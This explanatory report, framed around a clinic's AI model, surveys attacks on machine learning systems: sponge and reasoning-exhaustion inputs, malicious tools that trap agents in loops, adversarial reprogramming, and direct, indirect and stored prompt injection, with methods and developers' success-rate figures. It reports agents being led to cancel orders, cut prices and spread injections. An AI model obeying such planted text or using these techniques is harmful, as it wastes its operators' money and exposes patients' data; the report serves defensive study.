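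For vision-language models, the scores depend heavily on how much training the developer can do. An ordinary CLIP model scores zero on ImageNet when attacked at 4/255. Wang and colleagues reached 60% on a random sample of 1,000 images by attacking their model throughout its training on about a billion web images. Most groups can only fine-tune a finished model. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) describes fine-tuning a small version of CLIP. The resulting model beat six earlier methods, averaging 35.1% at 2/255 and 22.2% at 4/255 across 16 image datasets.

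Nie and colleagues report a higher figure, 64.0% on ImageNet at 4/255, from a method that leaves CLIP's parameters unchanged, filters the image and adjusts one early layer. This figure may be too high. In their tests, an earlier hardened model called FARE loses less than two points of average accuracy when the budget rises from 1/255 to 4/255. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, FARE drops from 70.8% on normal ImageNet photos to 35.4% at 4/255, and Cui and colleagues also find a steep fall. The versions of the model and the test images differ, but such a small loss suggests that the attacks Nie and colleagues used were too weak, so the 60% reported by Wang and colleagues is the safer figure.

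All these scores are for attacks that keep their changes to an image within a small limit. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that a hardened CLIP did worse than the standard version on natural adversarial images, which are difficult pictures with no tiny computed perturbation. A clinic that hardened its classifier against changes of 4/255 could not assume that the system was also safer against a blurred photo, a sticker or a picture of someone else's mole.

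## Inputs that exhaust a system

An attacker can slow a system down without making it give wrong answers. A denial-of-service input takes little effort to send but a lot of computation to process. If one crafted email takes the clinic's assistant as much computation as forty ordinary ones, other patients wait longer for a reply.

In a flooding attack, by contrast, the attacker sends a server more requests than it can handle, and each request may be ordinary. Operators respond by limiting how many requests each sender can make. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that a single well-formed input of normal size can make a model do a disproportionate amount of work, so it passes filters that count requests or measure their size. The answer may also stay correct, so an operator who monitors only answer quality can miss the attack. According to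 the comparison by Kiribuchi and colleagues, NIST lists attacks that use such inputs as "energy-latency" and MITRE lists them as "Cost Harvesting".

### Why the cost depends on the input

The clinic's photo classifier scales every picture to the same size and then does nearly the same calculations on each, so an attacker has little to work with. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It writes them one at a time, running the whole network for each, until it produces a marker that ends the text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request as

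cost ≈ k × (tokens read + reasoning tokens + answer tokens),

where k is the cost of one token. The formula is a simplification, because the model relates each new token to all the earlier ones, so tokens late in a long text cost more.

Reasoning tokens are the tokens a reasoning model generates to work through a problem before it answers, and they are often hidden from the user. Their number depends on the problem's apparent difficulty, and on difficult tasks they can far outnumber the tokens in the answer.

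Tool calls multiply the computation again. Suppose the clinic's assistant searches the records ten times for one question, and each search returns 2,000 tokens. After each search, the model processes all the results so far: 2,000 tokens, then 4,000, and so on up to 20,000, for a total of 110,000. Providers can reduce this computation by storing intermediate results, but the assistant still controls when it stops searching, and an attacker can influence that.

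Some vision systems have the same weakness. An object detector proposes many boxes that might contain something, then compares them to remove duplicates. Gu and colleagues note that the work of comparing them can grow with the square of the number of boxes, so a pattern that makes the detector propose many phantom objects can slow it down.

### Sponge examples

In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea of attacking a model by increasing the energy and time it uses. They searched for inputs that maximize both without being longer than normal ones, and tested image classifiers and language models that judged or translated sentences.

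For text, the researchers used a genetic algorithm. It ran a pool of random texts through the model and kept the tenth that required the most computation. It then spliced pairs of these, made some random changes, and repeated the process for up to 1,000 rounds. In the white-box version, the researchers estimated the number of operations from the model's internals. In the black-box version, they measured only how long the model took or how much energy it used.

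On one English-to-German translator, the energy used to process a short input rose 28-fold, from 8.6 to 239 joules, and the delay rose 24-fold. The effect varied a lot between tasks. An English-to-French translator used about four times its normal energy, and a model that judged whether sentences were grammatical used at most twice its normal energy.

The texts worked partly because they split into more tokens than normal text. The rare word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens, but with one letter mistyped it becomes seven. The search also favoured inputs that led to very long translations. Even random strings used more energy than normal text, 13.5 times as much in one task, so an attacker may not need to optimise the input.

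In a simulation of chips that save power by skipping multiplications by zero, inputs designed to exhaust the system made image classifiers use only 1% to 3% more energy. On ordinary graphics processors, the difference was too small to measure reliably.

The researchers also attacked a live service, Microsoft's Azure translator, with inputs of 50 characters. Normal text took 1 millisecond on average, while the slowest response to the attack took 6 seconds. This 6,000-fold increase overstates the effect of a typical sponge example because it compares an average with a maximum. Some translations ran to thousands of characters. The team ran its tests at night, one request at a time, and told Microsoft about the problem.

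### Making a model think too long

Reasoning models are a new target for attackers. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid decoy puzzles in web pages and documents that a model would consult to answer a user's question. The model solved the puzzle in its hidden reasoning and then answered the question as usual.

A Sudoku was a more effective decoy than problems people find harder. Three models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on the Sudoku and 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers suggest that a puzzle with many small, easily checked steps leads a model to keep checking and backtracking.

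The tests covered nine models on sets of factual questions and longer reasoning tasks. The largest increase was in OpenAI's o1, which went from about 160 reasoning tokens per question to 7,440, or 46 times as many, and still answered every question correctly. The increase was this large partly because the questions were easy. On longer reasoning tasks, o1 used 6 to 10 times its normal number of tokens, and DeepSeek-R1 used at most twice its normal number.

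Kumar and colleagues give mixed evidence for their conclusion that newer models are more vulnerable. Under attack, GPT-5 used more reasoning tokens than the older o3-mini on one set of questions (3,610 against 2,180) but fewer on another (2,940 against 4,900). Claude Fable 5 used more than twice as many as Claude 3.7.

For *ReasoningBomb*, Liu and colleagues trained a language model to write short, natural-sounding puzzles that make other models reason at length. Testing each puzzle on a real target would have become slower as the puzzles improved, eventually taking over three minutes per test. They instead trained a small predictor that estimates the length of the reasoning from a model's internal state in a fraction of a millisecond. Ten models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, generated an average of 18,759 tokens per request on the strongest set of puzzles, six to seven times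 as many as on harmless queries.

Kumar and colleagues tried *ReasoningBomb* on o1 with factual questions and retrieved documents, and it increased reasoning by a factor of only 1.12. Its puzzles were designed for an attacker who writes the whole request, so they may work badly in other people's questions.

### Making an agent loop

A cap on reply length limits how much a model can write at once, but an attacker can draw an agent into many replies. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked agents through a tool, such as an outside service that looks up addresses. Their malicious version of the tool withheld the result, reported that the job was still in progress, and requested another long call. After several rounds it returned the correct result. Instructions hidden in a document can also start such loops.

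In tests on six models, with each reply capped at 16,384 tokens, the agents under attack wrote 57,000 to 90,000 tokens per task, compared with 87 to 1,298 normally. The increase ranged from 66-fold to 658-fold. In 76% to 96% of tasks, depending on the model and test set, the attack succeeded and the agent still completed the user's task. Other work on the same machine ran at about half its normal speed. The tests used a simulated agent and simple tasks that needed only one tool, so the figures could be quite different for a commercial product.

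Kumar and colleagues tested commercial coding agents by planting decoys in the files the agents read. Reasoning tokens rose by factors of up to 2.8 for Claude Code, 4.3 for Codex and 12.7 for OpenCode, an open-source agent. All three still wrote programs that passed their tests.

### From extra cost to an outage

Suppose the clinic's assistant handles 10,000 requests a day at a cost of one unit each, and an attacker makes 1% of them cost 40 units. The total is then

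9,900 × 1 + 100 × 40 = 13,900 units,

which is 39% more than before. The attacker sends 1% of the requests and uses 29% of the computation. In general, if a share p of requests costs c times the normal amount, the load is multiplied by 1 + p(c − 1).

Whether patients notice the attack depends on the server's spare capacity. A server whose load rises from 60% to 83% of capacity can still keep up, but the same attack would push a server at 80% to 111%, and its queue would grow for as long as the attack lasted. An outage that cuts staff off from patients' records may also be a personal data breach.

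Liu and colleagues simulated a server that handled one request at a time and capped each response at 32,000 tokens. The legitimate requests were short factual questions. When 1% of requests were malicious, they took up 20.7% of the computing time. At 10%, they took up 64.3%, and the number of legitimate requests served per minute fell from 8.5 to 4.3, partly because each malicious request replaced a legitimate one in the simulation. These shares imply that a malicious request used roughly 16 to 26 times as much computing time as a legitimate one, so the factor of 40 in the example is somewhat high for a reasoning attack but low for a tool loop.

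### Who pays

Under pay-per-use pricing, the provider bills the account that made the request for tokens, including those used in hidden reasoning. An attacker who sends expensive questions from their own account therefore pays for them. But if a stranger emails a clinic and the clinic's AI assistant does the extra reasoning, the clinic pays and the model's provider earns more. Kumar and colleagues give a price of 50 dollars per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5. At that price, a 60,000-token tool loop costs 3 dollars, while a normal 260-token task costs about a cent.

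Security researchers call an attack that runs up the victim's bill "denial of wallet", a term from cloud computing that *Persistent Billable State* (2026) applies to agents that use tools. Because the provider has plenty of capacity, the service may never slow down, and the victim may discover the attack only when the bill arrives.

If a service is free or charges a flat subscription, the loss falls on whoever pays for the computation. This may be the model's developer, or a company that buys tokens and sells its own chatbot for a fixed monthly fee.

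### Limits, and honest users with hard questions

Automatic detection works poorly against the better attacks. Liu and colleagues combined a filter on incoming requests with a monitor that checked the start of each response. Together these flagged 1.6% of their puzzles and 1.1% of ordinary problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, so they barely distinguished the two. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, monitors flagged under 3% of the tool loops. Kumar and colleagues instead had a model paraphrase the retrieved documents first, which removed most of the extra reasoning but lowered accuracy from 60% to between 40% and 50%.

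Operators therefore rely mainly on limits. In the simulated server with 10% malicious requests, lowering the cap from 32,000 to 4,000 tokens cut the attacker's share of computing time from 64% to 27%. However, the ten models in the same study wrote nearly 12,000 tokens on average for an AIME problem. A cap of 4,000 would not affect simple questions but would cut off the responses to many hard ones, perhaps after the user had paid for the reasoning. The limit must also cover the reasoning, since capping only the visible answer does not stop a model from reasoning for too long.

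Time limits have a similar effect. Shumailov and colleagues proposed measuring how much computation normal inputs use before deployment and returning an error for any input that exceeds a threshold. This suits a translation system, because the length of a translation is fairly predictable, but works less well for a reasoning model. A patient's question about whether nine medicines interact may need fifty times as much computation as a question about opening hours.

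Limits on the number of tool calls also cap the loss but don't prevent the attack. Zhou and colleagues found that their attack usually still worked under tight limits and used up most of what they allowed. The limits also hurt honest users whose tasks need many steps, such as collecting test results from several hospitals. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting the total number of tokens an agent reads and writes across a task, and reports that this contained such attacks while normal tasks still worked.

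A spending quota protects the clinic's bank account only if it stops requests. Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026) explains that OpenAI's spending alerts only notify the customer, while a separate hard limit makes requests fail. Anthropic also rejects requests once a customer reaches the limit it has set. But if the whole clinic shares a single quota, an attacker can also cause an outage by using up the budget. If the month's budget is gone by the tenth, no patient can use the assistant until the limit resets or somebody raises it.

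Separate computation limits for different kinds of input reduce this problem. The clinic could set a low limit for email from unknown senders and a much higher one for a doctor's question. Kumar and colleagues suggest basing the amount of reasoning on the user's question alone, so that a planted document cannot raise it, though they did not test this. A patient with a hard question could get a slower reply or a reply from a person, which seems better than an error message.

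### Attacks outside the laboratory

Researchers' attacks on Azure and on the coding agents show that crafted inputs work on real products, but there is much less evidence of criminals using such inputs. *Clawdrain* (2026), a study of the OpenClaw agent, notes that there is little evidence from deployed systems about attacks through add-on instruction files.

Criminals with stolen access to a language model can run up the victim's bill with ordinary requests, which is simpler than using sponge examples. Business Standard (2026) summarizes a threat report on activity between July 2025 and June 2026. The report describes attackers who take over a company's access to language models for their own use, and another technique of generating activity just to increase the victim's bill.

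Large losses also happen by accident. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) recounts a case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report in which a financial company's accounting agent encountered a corrupted entry and kept trying to fix it. The agent made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, cost about 50,000 dollars and disrupted live transactions. A hard limit on steps or spending would have stopped the agent, just as it would have stopped an attacker.

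A company may also fail to recognise a deliberate attack. If the answers are correct and the reasoning is hidden, it could easily attribute a doubled bill to growing use.

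## Inputs that give a model new instructions

An attacker can also make a model do a different job from the one its operator set. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein gave the first clear demonstration in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018), where they made networks that sort photos into the 1,000 ImageNet classes count squares instead. They placed a small picture of one to ten white squares in the middle of a larger image and filled the rest with a computed pattern of coloured specks. They chose in advance which label would stand for each number, such as "tench" for one square, "goldfish" for two and "ostrich" for ten. With the pattern added, the best networks counted the squares almost perfectly.

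The researchers searched for the pattern w that minimises

the average of L(f(x + w), code(y)),

where x is the small picture on a blank background, y is the number of squares in it, and code(y) is the label that stands for that number. The search uses gradients, as many evasion attacks do, but a single pattern has to work on every picture. A different pattern made the same networks read handwritten digits. Networks with random parameters were much harder to reprogram, so the attack seems to reuse what a network learned for its original task.

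To reprogram a classifier in this way, an attacker needs knowledge of its parameters and a lot of computation. One ordinary sentence can be enough to give a language model a new task, because developers train these models to take their task from the input text.

### Direct, indirect and stored injection

The programmer Simon Willison gave prompt injection its name in September 2022. A prompt is the text a language model receives before it writes.

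Direct injections come from the user. A patient might tell a clinic's assistant to ignore the clinic's rules and show him the notes staff have written about him. Indirect injections arrive in material the model reads while working for somebody else, such as an email, a web page or the output of a tool. The user may never see the injected text, for instance because it is white on a white background. The attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, since one email can go to a thousand inboxes.

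Anthropic and OpenAI use the term "prompt injection" differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 defines it as a malicious instruction hidden in tool results, which covers only the indirect kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers both kinds and describes the direct kind as a user's attempt to override instructions from the developer or the system.

A stored injection stays in a place that later sessions read. Suppose a stranger's letter leads the clinic's assistant to save a false "standing preference" in its long-term memory. Three days later, a nurse opens a new session and asks about something else. The software loads the memory, and the model follows the planted preference. Deleting the letter would not remove the preference, because the memory holds its own copy. Text planted in a document collection works less predictably. The software retrieves a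 passage only when somebody asks a question close to it in meaning, so the attacker has to guess what people will ask.

Some injections can also make an agent copy the attack into email replies, files and chat posts, where other agents could read it. OpenAI's testers found this in simulated environments, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026).

### How jailbreaking differs

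A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give harmful help it was trained to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. The attacker is the model's user, whereas in an indirect injection the user is usually the victim.

The requests differ too. The assistant should forward a test result when a doctor asks. The request itself is harmless, so training a model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection, and the model has to detect that the request comes from the wrong person.

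Results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from the summer of 2026, suggest that resisting injections and refusing jailbreaks are separate skills. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), 0.05% of the direct injections written by an automated attacker succeeded against the model. But OpenAI reports that it refused 5.8% of a set of jailbreaks about high-risk biology. The gap overstates the difference, because OpenAI built the jailbreak set from prompts designed to break its earlier models and tested without the extra filters that run in its products. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, refused 97.3% of the same set.

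The categories can overlap. A patient who gets the clinic's assistant to ignore the clinic's rules has carried out a direct injection, and if he then gets it to explain how to forge a prescription, he has also jailbroken it. Text hidden in a web page may also use jailbreaking techniques when the attacker wants an action that the model would refuse even if its user requested it.

### No firm boundary between instructions and data

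When a doctor asks the clinic's assistant to summarise the morning's mail, the software assembles one long text from the clinic's standing instructions, the doctor's request and the emails, in that order. Special markers show where each part begins. The software then splits the text into tokens and converts each token into a vector. In every layer of the network, the vector for a token takes in information from the tokens before it, whichever part they came from. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token.

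The markers are therefore only part of what influences the model's prediction. Developers train models to give the clinic's instructions more weight than the emails, and carefully written software stops outsiders from inserting genuine markers. But no component checks whether a sentence came from the doctor before it affects what the assistant does. The model has only learned a tendency to ignore commands in emails, which a cleverly worded email can overcome.

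Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. Suppose a form on the clinic's website has a field for a surname, and poorly written software pastes the entry into the middle of an SQL command. An attacker can then enter punctuation that marks the end of the name, followed by a command of their own. The database runs that command too and may return everyone's records.

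Programmers can prevent this by sending the database the command first, with a placeholder where the surname belongs. The database works out the command's structure before it receives the surname, so it can compare the surname with stored names but cannot execute it.

Both attacks depend on mixing commands and data in one stream, so the comparison is accurate about the cause. But it is misleading about the remedy, because a language model does not fix the structure of its instructions before it reads the data. The nearest equivalent is to mark off the email and tell the model to treat it as data, but this only adds more text to the model's input. There is also no short list of dangerous characters to remove. VentureBeat, a technology news site, quotes Carter Rees, an executive at the company Reputation, who says that an innocuous phrase can be an attack, yet it "shares no commonality with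 known malware signatures".

A database never needs to treat a surname as a command, but people often want an assistant to follow instructions in a document. For example, a doctor might tell an assistant to do what a hospital asks in its letter, such as booking a scan and sending the last blood test. A model that ignored every instruction in its data would be safe from injection, but it could not do this job.

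Some techniques strengthen the boundary between instructions and data. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's spotlighting, which sets untrusted text apart from the rest. One version puts a special character between all the words of an email to mark their origin throughout. ASIDE, a design by Zverev and colleagues (2025), rotates the vectors of data tokens, a difference that an attacker who controls only the words can't remove. In both cases, the model still has to learn how to use the signal.

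### What the developers measured

Developers publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Some results give the share of all attack attempts that succeeded. Others give the share of test scenarios in which at least one of a fixed number of attempts succeeded, which can be far higher. OpenAI often reports robustness instead, the share of attacks that failed.

Press reports sometimes mix these measures. VentureBeat compared what four developers had published by the spring of 2026 and found no two disclosures alike. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks through connectors, which link a model to a user's other services. Anthropic reported that 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser. OpenAI's score corresponds to a success rate of 3.7%, but the two rates do not show which model is safer, because OpenAI tested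 GPT-5.5 against attacks it already knew, while professional attackers worked on Anthropic's browser test.

The table gives Anthropic's results for three Opus models. The rows for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are from tests in which the model could reason before acting. The attacks in the coding and desktop tests came from Shade, an automated tool made by Gray Swan, which sells security testing for AI.

| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Success without added safeguards | Success with added safeguards | Source |
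|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Browser | 100 per environment | 8.0% of attempts | 1.4% of attempts | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Browser | 10 per scenario | 31.5% of attempts, 81 of 129 scenarios | 0.08% of attempts, 1 of 129 scenarios | Anthropic |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Browser | 10 per scenario | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 2.09%, 15 of 40 | Anthropic |
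| Opus 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.8 | Operating a desktop | 200 per scenario | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 5.11%, 8 of 14 | Anthropic |
| Opus 5 | Operating a desktop | 200 per scenario | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 | Anthropic |

Two months after the release of Opus 4.8, Opus 5 resisted attacks much better in all three settings. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from a separate test with a different attacker, so they do not show that Opus 4.8 was less resistant than Opus 4.5. Safeguards also improved between releases. VentureBeat gives a figure of 0.5% for Opus 4.8 in the browser with the safeguards it was released with, while Anthropic later measured 0.08% with newer safeguards.

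More capable models do not always resist attacks better. Without safeguards, the browser attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and 0.93% of the time against the smaller Sonnet 5. Success rates also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%.

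Gray Swan also runs the benchmark that developers now cite most often to compare their models. It holds public competitions in which people attack AI agents, then keeps the attacks that work on several models. The British and American government institutes for AI testing helped build the benchmark, but Gray Swan is a vendor, and the developers it ranks are also its partners. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on a version with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's models ran without added safeguards, while the others ran as their makers offer them to the public, with or without filters.

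A later version has about 1,800 attacks. In the card for its next model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports 1.0% within 15 attempts for that model and 4.8% for Opus 5, more than double Opus 5's earlier score. OpenAI reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' attack sets differ by only six attacks, so the comparison, which favours Anthropic, is probably fair. Contestants had attacked competitors such as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro directly, and these models score worse partly because some of the attacks were made for them.

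In OpenAI's own tests, indirect injection attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra. Direct attacks succeeded against Astra 0.01% of the time.

The evidence for the smaller models in the family is weaker. Cross, citing a blog's analysis of the card, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and GPT-6 Luna resisted 95.80%. The Luna figure is doubtful because it means 4.20% of attacks succeeded, while TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports 2.94% for the previous Luna. The new model would then be worse, but OpenAI describes substantial improvement. Either the test changed or one of the figures is wrong.

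Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. It also reports that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

### Fifteen attempts at 0.2%

Attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

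1 − (1 − p)^k.

On the first version of the Gray Swan benchmark, 0.2% of single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in fifteen would be 1 − 0.998^15 = 3.0%, but the card reports 2.0%. The same gap appears for other models.

| Model and version of the benchmark | One attempt | Fifteen, if independent | Fifteen, as reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
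| Opus 5, first version | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.8, first version | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, first version | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| Opus 5, later version | 0.4% | 5.8% | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Fable 5.1, later version | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.0% | Anthropic |

Rounding accounts for part of the gap in the first row. A true rate of 0.15% would round to 0.2% and give 2.2% over fifteen attempts. But rounding can't explain the row for GPT-5.6 Sol, where the reported figure is about half the calculated one.

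The better explanation is that scenarios differ. If 27 of the 28 scenarios were completely safe and attacks in the remaining one succeeded 5.6% of the time, the average success rate would be 5.6% / 28 = 0.2%. After fifteen attempts, the attacker would have a 58% chance of success in the weak scenario and none in the others, for an average of 58% / 28 = 2.1%, which is almost exactly the reported figure. Extra attempts never succeed in the safe scenarios, and successes after the first in the weak scenario don't raise the average.

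The real distribution is surely less extreme, but it seems uneven. Anthropic found that most successful attacks on Fable 5.1 occurred in tasks where the model operates a graphical interface. Within fifteen attempts, attackers succeeded in 4.1% of those cases, in 0.3% of coding cases, and in almost none where the model only called tools. An earlier Gray Swan benchmark shows the same unevenness over more attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, one attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten 33.6% and a hundred 63%, whereas a hundred independent attempts, each with a 4.7% chance, would have succeeded more than 99% of the time.

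Even with the lower figure, the clinic's risk is far above the average if its assistant does the kind of work in which the model is weak. An attacker who finds that weakness can also use it again.

A test in which no attack succeeds also proves less when the attempts depend on each other. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. OpenAI tested "dots", agents built on GPT-6 Astra that read incoming mail and work without waiting for a request. In one test, an automated attacker made 2,638 attempts by email and never succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the limit would be 0.11%. But the attacker made them in 100 chains, each refining a single email step by step, and counting each chain as one attempt raises the limit to 3%. In another test, the agents received 16,600 malicious emails among harmless ones, and none of the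 attacks succeeded. Human testers did find weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive disclosures, and OpenAI tightened the rules on when to ask the user first.

### Training models to resist

Developers also use adversarial training against injection. Anthropic puts injections into simulated web pages and rewards the model for recognising them and declining to follow them.

OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-Red, to write the attacks. GPT-Red and a group of defending models learn together. In each training scenario, GPT-Red controls one input, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and earns a reward if the attack succeeds. The defender earns a reward for resisting and also for completing the user's original task. Without the reward for completing the task, the defender could learn to ignore everything it reads. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new kinds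 of attack.

To test the result, OpenAI rebuilt an earlier public competition and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over 100 dollars and offer it for 50 cents too, and to cancel another customer's order.

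OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One technique imitates the model's own reasoning, so that the model treats the attacker's text as a conclusion it has already reached. This worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in needless refusals.

The 0.05% failure rate against GPT-Red's direct injections understates the model's vulnerability, because the model had trained on attacks from the same source. Gray Swan's attacks were indirect and came from outside, and they broke the same model 20% to 27% of the time when given 15 attempts. Hardened image classifiers have a similar limitation, but the budget e at least defines how large a change their training covered, while nobody has a comparable measure of how far one sentence is from another.

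### Filters and probes

A developer can also add an input classifier, a second model that reads each email or web page before the main model does and flags anything that resembles an injected instruction. Anthropic uses what it calls probes to check the results of tool calls for such instructions before the model acts on them. In machine learning, a probe is usually a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, so it needs much less compute than a second full model.

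Some filters stop far more attacks than others. In Anthropic's browser extension, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the first set of safeguards, and 1.4% with an improved set. According to VentureBeat, Meta's filters cut successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a public set of 97 tasks.

A further filter can check what the model is about to do. Anthropic's "auto mode" combines probes on incoming text with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. This combination produced the zero result in the browser test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* draws an optimistic conclusion from that result but notes that it applies only with auto mode on. A company that builds its own assistant on the bare model may not have the same protection.

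A safeguard against one danger can also weaken protection against another. When Fable 5.1 receives a request that looks like a cyberattack, a classifier passes it to the older Opus 4.8, which was less resistant to the attacks in the coding test. In that test, the classifier passed on 95% of the requests that got a valid response, and the attacker succeeded in 9.26% of all attempts. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

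### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A fixed set of attacks becomes an easier test over time, because developers learn which attacks it contains or train on similar ones. Scores rise until they no longer separate one model from another. Anthropic has retired an older Gray Swan benchmark for this reason, and OpenAI has dropped its connector test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that a version of GPT-5.6 Sol got a perfect score of 1.000 on the connector test in its last months of use. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about a quarter of the time.

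In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Earlier defences against evasion attacks had also failed when attackers adapted to them.

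The newest evidence comes from a stronger version of Gray Swan's Shade tool, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks for the Fable 5.1 card. The original had succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 in coding tasks, and in 2.68% when the test was repeated. The stronger version succeeded in 90.93%. With probes on, the rate was 18.21%, so the probes stopped about four out of five attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Attacks still succeeded in all 40 scenarios, because an attacker with 200 attempts needs only one to work.

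Some of these successes were against Opus 4.8, because the same classifier also passes some requests sent to Opus 5 to Opus 4.8. In the repeat of the original test, it passed on 57% of requests. If the share was similar with the stronger attacker, at least 34% of all attempts must have succeeded against Opus 5 itself, even if every attempt passed to Opus 4.8 succeeded. Fable 5.1 did better, because Opus 4.8 had answered every request that succeeded in its test.

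Anthropic calls this test highly permissive. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios used in the test and gave it 200 attempts at each. A criminal writing to the clinic does not know how the assistant is set up and risks discovery with every failed email, so the 90.93% overstates everyday risk. But the 0.56% came from an equally permissive test, with the same scenarios and number of attempts, and a better attacker showed that it was too low by a factor of more than a hundred.

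Ordinary attackers succeed much less often than automated attacks. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which people sent 6,000 emails to an assistant running Opus 4.6, trying to make it reveal a secret. None of the emails worked, although automated attacks on the same model had often succeeded in a graphical interface.

### Whether the problem can be solved

One argument against a general solution is that an assistant cannot use the text it reads without letting that text affect what it does. An identically worded request to send a blood test to a certain address may be legitimate in a hospital's letter but an attack in a stranger's. The model must therefore judge who wrote the text and whether its user would want it to comply. An attacker can fake the evidence for both, and no finite amount of training covers every way of doing so.

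Security officials and developers have largely accepted this. SuperAlign cites a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that the problem may never be fully solved within the model, because current designs cannot reliably separate data from instructions. The Decoder reports that OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025.

The argument combines two problems, and only one of them depends on current designs. A better architecture might reliably track where each word came from, but the assistant would still have to judge whether the doctor wants it to follow the hospital's letter. A human secretary can get that wrong too.

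A defence can be useful without being perfect. Companies still use email even though people fall for fraudulent messages. Between May and July 2026, the attack success rate in Anthropic's browser test fell from 31.5% to 3.7% without any added safeguards. OpenAI's rate for indirect attacks fell by a factor of 18 between two models. If this continues, attacks may require so much skill and so many attempts that most attackers will choose an easier target.

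Falling attack success rates show that models can improve, but not that they can stop a determined attacker. Suppose the clinic's assistant reads 10,000 emails a day, of which ten are attacks. At a success rate of 0.2%, one attack would succeed about every 50 days. At 18%, the stronger Shade's rate with probes on, nearly two would succeed each day. The clinic's actual rate would depend mostly on who is attacking, which the clinic doesn't control.

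The impossibility argument seems right that no defence can guarantee safety, and the falling attack success rates are good evidence about attackers of ordinary skill. Both fit Willison's view of the 6,000 failed emails. He thinks training has made attacks much harder, but he would still not deploy an assistant where one successful injection could cause irreversible damage. For the clinic, the assistant's access to records and its ability to send them elsewhere therefore matter at least as much as its benchmark score.

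## How a hijacked assistant discloses personal data

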